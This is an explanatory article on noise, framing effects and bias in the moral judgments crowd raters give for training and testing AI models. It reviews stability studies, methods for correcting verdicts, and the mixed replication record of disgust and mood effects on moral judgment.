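# Removing bias from moral training labels: reflection, rewording and consistency checks

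## What moral training labels are and what would make one better

A moral label is a person's recorded judgment of a moral case, or of an AI system's answer to one, that developers use to train or test a model. The people who make these judgments, called raters, might assess a short story about a broken promise, a choice between two patients, or a pair of chatbot replies to someone who wonders whether to report a colleague. Raters are often crowd workers paid a small fee per task.

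Raters' verdicts shift with the wording of a case, its place in the sequence, haste, group loyalty and chance, which few raters would defend as reasons. Psychologists and AI researchers have tried many remedies, from asking raters to reflect to statistically correcting contradictory answers afterwards. An experiment can determine whether a remedy changes verdicts, but it is harder to tell whether the new verdicts are better, because that depends on a standard and every available standard is open to a serious objection.

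### From the screen to the model

One kidney is available for two patients. Anna is 35, has waited one year for a transplant and drank heavily before her diagnosis. Ben is 55, has waited four years and never drank. A rater reads the case and the question "Who should get the kidney?" and clicks on Ben. A database stores the click as the verdict, next to the text of the case. It doesn't record the rater's hesitation, reason, or passing thought that a coin toss might be fairer.

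Suppose 20 raters see the case and 14 choose Ben. The collector can store only the majority answer or keep the 14–6 split. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual next step. The developer takes pairs of a situation s and a judgment j, and adjusts the model to minimize −Σ log p(j | s), which makes the recorded judgments as probable as possible. If the developer trains on all 20 verdicts, the model does best on this case by giving Ben a probability of 0.7. If the developer trains on only the majority answer, the model does best by giving Ben a probability as close to 1 as it can, so it doesn't learn that the raters disagreed.

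A model that sorts acts into permissible and wrong is a classifier. Chatbot developers more often show raters two answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. They commonly fit it using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. They then use the scores to train the chatbot, so raters' choices also affect its answers to questions that no rater saw.

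Labels are also used as answer keys for testing models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests of moral competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. On such a test, a model that copies the raters' mistakes gets a perfect score.

Moral datasets differ in where their cases and verdicts come from, and the two can have different sources. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets and found four sources: text collected from the web, laypeople, scholars, and language models. Three early datasets illustrate the main forms. ETHICS pairs short scenarios with verdicts, many of them tied to a particular moral theory. Scruples takes anecdotes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is in the wrong, and adds pairs of actions that raters compare. Social-Chem-101 collects rules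 of thumb about everyday conduct, with a judgment on each action. The survey shows that most of the 45 datasets descend from these three, all of which rely mainly on Reddit and crowd work. A quirk in how the original raters saw their cases can therefore recur in a dozen later datasets that look independent.

### Noise, bias and disagreement

If a rater picks Ben today and Anna next week for no systematic reason, the change is noise, meaning variation with no consistent direction. Researchers have measured how often this happens, and it is too often to ignore.

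Bias is a consistent shift of verdicts in one direction, caused by something that the chosen standard counts as morally irrelevant. Suppose the case also gives Anna's odds in surgery. One version says she has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and another says she has a 10 percent chance of dying. The facts are identical, so if more raters choose Ben after reading the second version, the wording has biased them.

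Raters can also disagree reasonably. One rater thinks that because Ben has been on the list for four years, nobody should get a kidney ahead of him. Another thinks a scarce kidney should go to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Both know the facts and would give the same answer next month, and neither has made a mistake that a better procedure would catch.

More raters help with only the first of these. Suppose raters would split evenly without any wording effect, and the "chance of dying" version moves 15 in every 100 from Anna to Ben, so that Ben's expected share is 65 percent. The sampling error of a share p among n raters is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 11 percentage points for 20 raters and about 1 point for 2,000. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 65 percent, but that is still 15 points from the undistorted figure of 50. Biases that differ from rater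 to rater can partly cancel, as when one favors the young and another the old, but the effect of wording that everyone reads does not. A larger sample also doesn't resolve the dispute between waiting time and life-years, though a majority label will hide it. And if each rater answers only once, a 14–6 split could come from two firm camps or from 20 people who are all wavering, so the collector has to ask the same people again to find out which.

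When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average lands near the truth because the ox has a true weight and the errors scatter around it. Talat and colleagues go further than criticizing how labels are averaged. They consider it a category error to treat morality like the ox's weight, because they deny that moral questions have such answers. They point to hostility toward Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe and would survive any averaging. Even if moral questions do have true answers, averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares, just as a crowd would misjudge the ox if everyone saw it through the same magnifying glass.

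### The question already shapes the label

The collector's choice of question affects the verdicts before any rater gets tired or partisan. Talat and colleagues note that "Should I do my homework?" can ask what I want, what serves my goals or what the rules require, and only the last is plausibly an ethical question. They found the same ambiguity in Delphi, a 2021 language model that gives moral verdicts on situations users type in. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but not a moral judgment.

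*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a subtler difference, between two ways a platform can detect rule violations. The platform can ask raters whether a rule has been broken, or ask them only for the facts that the rule mentions and let a computer draw the conclusion. Logically, the two methods should agree.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features. The pet code prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive, according to the University of Toronto's summary of the study. For each code, the team used 2,000 images or text snippets, and 20 crowd workers labeled each one in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, raters saw no rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers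 counted a violation if a rater marked any of the three. In the normative condition, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

Raters who judged only facts reached more verdicts of violation in all four settings. The average excess was under 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Raters in the normative condition were also less likely to report that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. Verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8 percent of all meals and 63 percent of contentious ones. The evidence for forum comments is weaker and rests on the average shift, because only 3.5 percent of individual comments differed significantly, which is no more than chance could produce at the researchers' 5 percent threshold.

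Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the normative raters knew more about the setting. They told another group of fact-judging raters what the features were for, such as identifying clothes suitable for an office or school. The gap remained, as it did when they asked about compliance instead of violation. Whether raters gave their verdict or their reasons first made no significant difference. The researchers guess that raters give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone, since declaring a dog's owner a rule-breaker may do more harm than misdescribing the dog.

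The gap carried over into models. Classifiers trained on the descriptive labels classified too many items as violations, and their average loss of accuracy matched what the team got by corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or by discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. Part of that result follows from the set-up, because the test items had normative labels, which favored models trained on normative labels. That test is fair if the aim is to reproduce how people apply rules, but it doesn't settle which group judged the dogs correctly. Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question whether sound judgment starts from the facts or from the verdict. Their experiment does establish that two reasonable questions about the same picture produce different datasets, even with 20 raters per item.

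### When a changed verdict is a better one

If the rater who chose Ben takes ten more minutes and switches to Anna, the collector will want to know whether to keep the new label.

A modest test is to ask the rater the same question again a month later. If the answer is still Anna, the choice was at least not random. This test is easy to run and needs no moral theory, and a model can learn little from a label that fails it. But a rater who denies kidneys to every former drinker out of contempt will also give the same answer both times, so stability doesn't rule out bias.

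So the collector might count it as an improvement when raters stop responding to features that should not matter. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, reports early survey results on which features should matter when allocating kidneys. Nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likely success of the transplant should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Respondents were split on criminal records, mental health and the number of dependents. The standard works only for the features people agree on. Most respondents wanted drinking like Anna's to count, but others think it unfair to hold it against her, so the two groups would disagree about whether a rater who stopped counting it had shed a bias or overlooked a relevant fact.

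Coherence concerns how a rater's verdicts fit together across cases. A rater who prefers Anna because she has more years ahead, but elsewhere gives a kidney to a 60-year-old over an otherwise similar patient of 30, needs to explain the difference. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people adjust their case verdicts and their principles to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Critics answer that beliefs can fit together and still be false, and that the rater could restore the fit by changing either verdict. Defenders reply that the method in its wide form also tests verdicts against rival principles, arguments and background theories, including what psychologists know about bias. Such testing is realistic for a philosopher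 with years to spend, but a rater with a minute per case can at best make the verdicts already given more consistent.

The collector could show the rater both verdicts, explain what happened in between, and ask which one the rater stands by. This imposes nobody else's values, but people who have changed their minds usually endorse the change, whatever caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of a moral conversion, in which someone comes to accept the worldview of Marx or of Nietzsche. Either convert would sincerely approve of the new outlook. If a clever argument for Anna wins the rater over, and an equally clever one for Ben would have won the rater back, then we can't tell from the rater's later endorsement whether the rater learned something or was only persuaded.

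The most demanding standard is the verdict of a judge without human failings. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, and is, as Giubilini and Savulescu summarize it in *The artificial moral advisor*, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The obvious objection is that nobody can consult such an observer or foresee what it would say. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), replies that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, and that we get closer to the observer's verdict whenever we learn relevant facts or notice our own biases. He grants that people will go wrong in complex cases where they lack crucial knowledge. This is a large concession for someone who collects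 labels, because complex cases are where a correction would be worth paying for, and there are no known correct answers to check the prediction against.

Rawls had earlier described something closer to human reach. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, starts from competent judges: people of normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, weigh reasons with an open mind, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Their judgments count as considered only under seven conditions:

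- The judge faces no foreseeable consequences for the verdict.
- The judge stands to gain nothing from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and not very difficult one.
- A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair hearing.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
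- The judge has not derived the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

The click on Ben does well on the first two conditions and badly on most of the rest. The patients are invented, the inquiry was a few sentences long, nobody spoke for Anna, and no one asked the rater how sure they were. A collector could fix some of this with fuller cases and a confidence question. The demand for agreement is more troubling. Rawls says that if competent judges disagree about a type of case, none of their judgments on it are considered judgments. Applying that rule to training data would remove the kidney case and most of the questions on which people want guidance.

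### Training on corrected verdicts

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose building the correction into the AI. Their example is a transplant surgeon who learns at 3 a.m. that a kidney is available and must choose a patient within minutes, half asleep and without time to read the charts. They would rather model what that surgeon would say if informed, clear-headed and impartial.

Their method starts with surveys on which features should and should not influence the choice. The researchers then build cases in which the accepted features conflict, let each participant choose a patient or flip a coin, and fit a model to that person's choices. Next come the corrections, each with its own experiment:

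- **Ignorance.** Give participants different amounts of information and measure how far their verdicts move. The model can then predict what a poorly informed participant would have said with more knowledge.
- **Confusion.** Describe the patients by three, six or nine features. If a feature carries great weight only in the crowded version, overload may be the cause.
- **Partiality.** Leave out race, gender and the like, then compare the chances of, say, a black and a white patient who are otherwise alike, and adjust for any remaining gap, since a detail such as a postal code can let race back in.

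The idea is modeled on US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirmation of that claim, but they say they have not tested all of their own corrections.

Someone has to define the correction, and critics can say that whoever does so chooses the morality. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg anticipate this objection and argue that people already fault one another for ignorance, confusion and bias, so correcting for these in a model only holds people to standards they accept. But people who accept these standards can still disagree about how to apply them. A collector who tells raters how often heavy drinkers relapse after a transplant will probably push verdicts one way, and a collector who tells them how much of addiction is inherited may push them the other.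 Both sets of facts are true and arguably relevant. Confusion is also hard to identify, because a feature that matters only in a richer description may matter there for good reason, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it is hard to tell when it does.

Giubilini and Savulescu would reduce the problem by basing the ideal observer on each person's own principles and values. This suits an adviser with one user, but a training set combines judgments from thousands of raters, and somebody must still decide whose principles govern the correction when they conflict. Balagopalan and colleagues ask dataset makers to disclose the exact question that raters saw. The same reasoning applies to corrections. If a collector keeps the raw verdicts and publishes the rule that altered them, people with a different view of the kidney case can undo the change.

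## Measuring how much labels vary before correcting them

The noise floor is the rate at which verdicts change when a collector asks raters the same question again without trying to change their answers. A collector who doesn't know this rate can't tell whether a correction did anything. For example, if a fifth of raters switch patients in the kidney case after being asked to reflect, many of them might have switched anyway if the collector had simply asked them again.

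### Hiding repeats among new cases

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed crowd workers 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three of them easy and three meant to divide people. The researchers randomly swapped the patients' left and right positions and reordered their features to make repeats harder to recognize. Swapping positions also exposes raters who always click on the left, who would otherwise look perfectly stable.

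Each session included two attention checks, in which one of the patients would lose years of life from the transplant. The researchers discarded any session in which the rater failed either check. In the second of their two studies, raters were asked to confirm each choice in a window. They went back to change their choice on a repeated case less than 2 percent of the time, so accidental clicks probably explain little of the variation.

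A commercial collector can do this more cheaply. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. The paper also recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater changes 20 percent of their answers, the standard error on that rate is 9 percentage points even with 20 repeats. That is precise enough to catch someone clicking at random, but not to rank careful raters.

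Some AI researchers already check how consistent their raters are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters score some pairs of AI answers again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and included catch items in which both answers were identical. The raters' scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but they were judging form and meaning, not morality.

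### Two measures of stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measure stability in two ways. Response stability concerns one repeated case:

response stability = (times the rater gave their most frequent verdict) ÷ (times the rater saw the case)

A rater who chooses Ben in eight showings out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. With two options, the lowest possible value is 0.5. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the fraction of showings in which the rater departs from their usual verdict.

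Model stability concerns how the rater weighs the patients' features. The researchers fit a simple statistical model to a rater's 60 verdicts from one session and another to the verdicts from a later session. They then have both models predict the rater's choice on the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. If p_obs is the share of pairs on which the predictions match, and p_exp is the share that would match by chance, then

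model stability = (p_obs − p_exp) ÷ (1 − p_exp)

If two models agree on 80 percent of pairs and chance alone would give 50 percent, they score 0.6. A rater can score well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other. They may weigh features the same way every day but change their answers on close calls, or they may answer the six repeated pairs consistently while changing how they judge the rest.

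### How much raters vary

In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, raters almost always gave the same answer each time they saw an easy pair. On pairs that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 14 percent of the time according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 10 to 18 percent. The samples were small, with 19 raters in one study and 52 in the other. Only 5 of the 52 answered consistently on every repeated pair.

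Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version, with up to five sessions about two days apart. They analyzed the 404 people who had valid answers from at least three sessions. Average departures ranged from 6 to 20 percent depending on the pair, and were more common when some features favored one patient and some the other. Of the 1,410 people who started, the less careful ones were probably more likely to drop out or fail the checks, so the typical crowd worker may be less consistent than the 404 analyzed.

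Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason raters change their verdicts. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' contested pairs, raters took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual verdict and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Raters were least consistent when, by their own weighting, the two patients had nearly equal claims. Discarding unstable cases would therefore lose useful information, because a close call between Anna and Ben shows more about how a rater trades waiting time against life-years than a case in which everything favors Ben.

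Model stability is harder to interpret because one session's answers don't fully determine the rule a rater is following. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, models of the same rater from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the 74 percent or so for models of different raters. But for a simulated rater who applied one fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed only 88 percent of the time. So more than half of the roughly 20 percent disagreement between models of the same rater would appear even if the rater were perfectly consistent.

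Unstable raters are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each rater's own verdicts, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for raters who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on all raters' verdicts. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation in a rater's verdicts.

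People's judgments also change in moral dilemmas other than those about kidney patients. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a seven-point scale, then did so again about a week later. On average, 14 percent of verdicts crossed the midpoint. The figure was 8 percent for a surgeon who could kill one patient for organs, and 20 percent for a bystander who could divert poison gas toward one worker instead of five. Most of these reversals were not small, since the average one covered more than half the scale. After another week, 241 of the participants answered a third time, and 12 percent of verdicts crossed the midpoint.

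Luttrell and Togans (2021) found in five longitudinal studies that people's attitudes on a topic are more stable when they consider the topic a moral one. But people with a firm general attitude can still be undecided about a particular case. Responses to general moral statements are also no more stable than judgments of particular cases by some measures. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas with two questionnaires about morality and found similar stability for all three.

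Raters can be even less consistent when comparing AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer both times in only 68 percent of them. This rate was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets of the kind used to train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People scored AI answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to an AI in PluriHarms. The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They report that 20 percent of 683 PRISM pairs and 36 percent of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.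 In an appendix that counts far more PRISM pairs, the rate is about 55 percent.

These figures all mix noise with other sources of variation, so none of them is a noise floor. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same AI answer, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers. Some of the PluriHarms requests also differ in substance. Among pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 29 percent had scores more than 15 points apart, but the wording differed, so this figure includes both noise and the effects of wording (framing effects).

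The cleanest evidence is 44 PRISM cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to an identical answer from the same AI model. The researchers sorted these by hand into four kinds, each of which calls for a different response:

- Non-attitudes (25 cases), where the rater has no view to report. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers would discard such labels or give them less weight.
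- Constructed preferences (14 cases), which the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other. Here the collector should ask a better question.
- Measurement artifacts (4 cases), where the rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task. One rater gave 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the question. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
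- Genuine but unsettled preferences (1 case). A rater gave 63 and 85 to an AI that had agreed with a political statement. The researchers would keep these labels.

The sorting depends on what the researchers think a person could plausibly care about, so it can't establish that a particular rater had no opinion. Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned contested values. Because the researchers examined only mismatched scores, the cases don't show how often raters repeat their own scores.

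Dropping inconsistent raters can introduce a bias of its own. In PluriHarms, raters with below-average inconsistency judged requests 13 points more harmful than the others did, and filtering out the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise skews ratings toward permissiveness. But their measure counts raters as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot within a theme such as privacy, so someone who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones could be counted as inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

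### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose raters depart from their usual verdict on a case 12 percent of the time, which is typical of the contested kidney pairs. If a rater judges the same case twice, the answers differ when exactly one of them is the usual verdict. Either answer can be the unusual one, so the probability is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 21 percent. If 21 percent of verdicts change after a reflection step, that is not by itself evidence that reflection had an effect, because about as many would have changed if raters had only been asked twice.

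Published rates need this conversion before anyone compares them. Boerstler and colleagues' 10 to 14 percent is how often answers departed from the usual verdict, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14 percent is how often two answers differed. A 14 percent difference rate corresponds to a departure rate of about 8 percent, so the dilemma verdicts were steadier than the contested kidney verdicts, at least if we ignore moves to and from the midpoint of the scale.

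The formula assumes that all raters waver equally. If some never waver and others answer at random, the same average departure rate produces fewer changes, and the floor falls by twice the variance of the raters' departure rates. For one of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs, departures averaged 12 percent with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, which lowers the floor from 21 to about 17 percent. The calculation is good enough to warn a collector against relying on a weak result, but a collector testing a technique should measure the floor on the same kind of raters and cases.

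### A fair test of a technique

Collectors can use a control group to measure how much labels vary without a correction technique. Every rater first gives a verdict. The collector then randomly assigns some raters to the technique, such as a reflection step, and only asks the others again, after the same delay and with the same shuffling. Random assignment matters because raters who volunteer to reflect may be the most inclined to change their minds.

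The control group must also judge the same cases as the reflection group. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts a second time. They agreed much better the second time, and their scores changed most on the texts where they had first disagreed most. Chance would produce some of this convergence, because large disagreements are partly accidental and the same accidents rarely happen twice. A collector who sends only contested cases to a reflection step will see the same convergence and may credit reflection for it.

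The collector should report the direction of the changes as well as the rate. Suppose 60 of 100 raters first choose Ben and 40 choose Anna. With a 12 percent departure rate, noise moves about 10.5 raters in each direction, so about 21 percent change their answer but the split stays at 60–40. Those 10.5 are 26 percent of Anna's supporters but only 18 percent of Ben's, so a collector who looked only at these percentages might conclude that re-reading the case favors Ben. If 18 raters in the reflection group move from Anna to Ben and 3 move the other way, the rate of change is also 21 percent, but Ben gains 15 supporters, while the control group would show no gain.

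In PluriHarms, about a quarter of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two wordings of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and nearly as many did so for two wordings of a question about security research. The average score for the reactor request differed by 15 points between wordings, which suggests a bias. The average for the security question differed by only 1 point, so the individual changes nearly canceled out.

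Such tests need many raters. If each rater judges one case, the collector needs about 300 raters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 21 to 31 percent in the share of labels that change, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

### Telling moral learning from noise

Asking a third time helps to tell whether a rater who switched to Anna has changed their mind. If the switch was noise, one of the first two answers was the rater's usual verdict and the other was a departure from it, with either order equally likely. The third answer will then match the second half the time, however often the rater departs from their usual verdict. If the usual verdict changed, and the rater still departs from it 12 percent of the time, the third answer will match the second in nearly 88 percent of cases. A match rate between these two figures suggests that some switches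 were noise and others were real changes.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used their third wave in this way. Participants who had reversed a verdict once had about five times the odds of reversing it again, which the researchers take as evidence that the changes did not come from reasons. That conclusion seems too strong. With 12 percent of verdicts reversing overall, those odds imply that roughly a third of the reversed verdicts flipped back, whereas half would have if the changes were pure noise. Verdicts that moved to the midpoint make this comparison less exact, but some of the changes may well have lasted.

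The other two tests are better evidence against moral learning. Scores on questionnaires and puzzles that measure reflective thinking did not reliably predict who changed their answers. Only 19 percent of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, although people can't always report accurately why they changed.

Even a consistent trend doesn't show which labels are better. Keswani and colleagues found that some raters relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These raters may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should train on their later verdicts. They may also have grown tired, which would make the earlier verdicts better. The researchers conclude that it's impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert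 reader relabel segments of three Sumerian myths months later. The reader used much the same sequence of labels but began each label a step earlier or later, so the changes were neither random nor an obvious improvement.

Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that a rater who thinks Anna and Ben have equal claims may pick either one on a given day without changing their view. If the screen offers only two buttons, the collector will record that view as noise. A third button for a tie would let the collector record it correctly.

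## Disgust, mood and fatigue in the rating session

A rater may be smelling old fish in the kitchen bin, feeling cheerful after good news, or judging the two-hundredth case of the evening, without the collector knowing. These conditions have no bearing on whether Anna or Ben should get the kidney, but they might still affect the verdict. Feelings that pushed verdicts both ways would only add noise, but if disgust reliably made people more condemning, it would bias the labels in a way that nobody could detect by reading the cases.

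### A feeling from somewhere else

In the 2000s psychologists reported that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "take" or "often". Participants rated moral offenses as worse when the description contained their word. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) induced disgust with fart spray, a filthy desk, a disgusting memory and a film scene set in a revolting toilet. The spray made judgments harsher, but the other three did so only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) got a larger effect by serving participants a bitter herbal drink.

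The usual explanation is misattribution, in which people treat their feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging. A rater who feels queasy from a smell, but doesn't notice the cause, takes the queasiness as a reaction to the shoplifter they are reading about. Raters who do notice the source should discount the feeling. In a pilot study by Schnall's team, participants who plunged their arms into a gooey substance judged no more harshly than anyone else, and the team's explanation was that the source of the disgust was too obvious. But Landy and Goodwin (2015) point out in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that a foul drink is just as obvious and produced one of the largest effects on record, and an explanation that fits both results predicts very little.

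### The replication record

Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments (31 published, 19 unpublished) in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the cases. The average effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If every rater in a batch were disgusted, an effect of that size would turn a 50–50 split into roughly 54–46.

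Even that estimate may be too high. The published experiments had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Small published studies tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if small studies that find nothing go unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin applied a standard correction, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are symmetrical, the published average fell to −0.01. The correction is crude because it relies on guesses about the missing studies, but the real unpublished studies also averaged close to zero. Some of the experiments also confounded disgust with disapproval, because a participant at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter rather than disgusted.

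Smells and tastes seemed to be an exception, with clearly larger effects than pictures or memories, so the bitter drink was an obvious effect to retest. Eskine's team had tested 57 people and found d = 1.09 against water and 1.22 against a sweet drink. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 replications with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. Participants heard that the study concerned arm movements, drank a shot of bitters, water or fruit punch, and rated six stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and one about a politician who takes bribes.

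Participants found the bitters disgusting, as intended, rating them 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, against 1.4 for water. But the average wrongness rating on a 100-point scale was 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The difference between bitters and water was statistically significant in one of the researchers' analyses and not in another. Many participants suspected what the drink was for, which could have hidden an effect. Among those who didn't, the average was higher after bitters (72.4) than after water (67.9), but it was almost as high after punch (72.2), so disgust can't explain the increase.

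*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) also found no effect of disgust in 1,412 people, even among those most attentive to their bodies. Landy and Goodwin had found tentative signs that disgust makes people condemn neutral acts (d = 0.21 across 13 studies). But *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* (2020) reports two experiments, with 87 and 510 people, whose results favor no effect on such acts. The larger experiment also found no effect on wrong acts.

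A Japanese replication, *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* (Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka, 2023), is weaker evidence. It had 249 online workers spend six minutes describing something that had made them feel sick, while another 249 described their day at home. The original study's effect was d = 0.88, and the replication's were between −0.05 and 0.03. But by the end of the survey the first group felt no more disgusted than the second, so the experiment hardly tested how disgust affects judgment. It does suggest that disgust is hard to sustain in online workers.

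The evidence is less consistent for the related claim that feeling clean makes people more lenient. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) found more lenient judgments after people worked with words about cleanliness, and after they washed their hands following a disgusting film clip. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments with the original materials and found no effect, though they had enough participants for a better than 99 percent chance of detecting effects of the original size. Schnall, in *Clean Data*, objected that so many of the new participants gave the most severe ratings that there was little room for a difference to appear.

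The open-science group FORRT's replication database lists three failures, three successes and one mixed result for the 2008 study *With a Clean Conscience*. One of the successes found the effect only among participants who put little effort into the task, and FORRT's *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* lists two failed attempts to repeat that finding. The blog post *Dr Schnall's R-Index* (2014) estimates the true effect at between 0 and 0.2, compared with the original 0.6, so a small effect is still possible.

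In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) argues that social priming effects, a group that includes the dirty-desk effect, have repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up. A meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues (2021) found an average framing effect of d = 0.50.

### Raters who are easily disgusted

People who are easily disgusted in general judge more harshly, and such differences between raters probably matter much more than smells in the room. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. The correlation was strongest between sexual disgust and judgments about sanctity, meaning offenses against bodily or spiritual purity. If a collector split raters at the median of disgust sensitivity,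 the two halves' average judgments would differ by about 0.37 standard deviations, more than three times Landy and Goodwin's estimate for disgust induced in the laboratory.

The correlation doesn't show that disgust causes the condemnation. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice other people's dirt more, and so feel disgust more often. Landy and Piazza found in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* that the link isn't specific to morality. They asked 202 people to rate the wrongness of moral offenses, breaches of school rules, and merely unwise acts such as eating junk food or running in the rain. Disgust sensitivity correlated with the ratings about equally for all three, at 0.30, 0.32 and 0.31. A tendency to feel angry correlated more strongly with ratings of the unwise acts, at 0.41. In further studies, disgust-sensitive people gave harsher ratings of competence and more extreme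 aesthetic judgments. So some of what looks like a moral outlook may be a habit of giving extreme ratings.

It is better to recruit raters who resemble the people whose judgments the labels are meant to represent than to screen out raters who are easily disgusted. Screening them out would make the labels more lenient, especially about sex and purity, where people disagree about values and there is no agreed standard for deciding which raters are right. It would also remove more conservatives than liberals, since conservatives tend to score higher on disgust sensitivity.

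General harshness is easier to deal with. Someone who rates every act ten points worse than other people do can still rank the acts in the same order, so the collector can ask which of two acts is worse. If all raters see similar cases, the collector could instead subtract each rater's average from their ratings, but this also erases a sincere view that most of the acts are seriously wrong.

### Good and bad moods

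Research on mood has mostly used sacrificial dilemmas. In *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, Klenk (2021) reviewed 53 articles and reported average effects as g, a measure similar to d. Good moods made consequentialist verdicts more common (g = 0.39; five studies, 604 people). Sadness made them less common (g = 0.21; two studies, 239 people), and so did stress (g = 0.41; two studies, 115 people).

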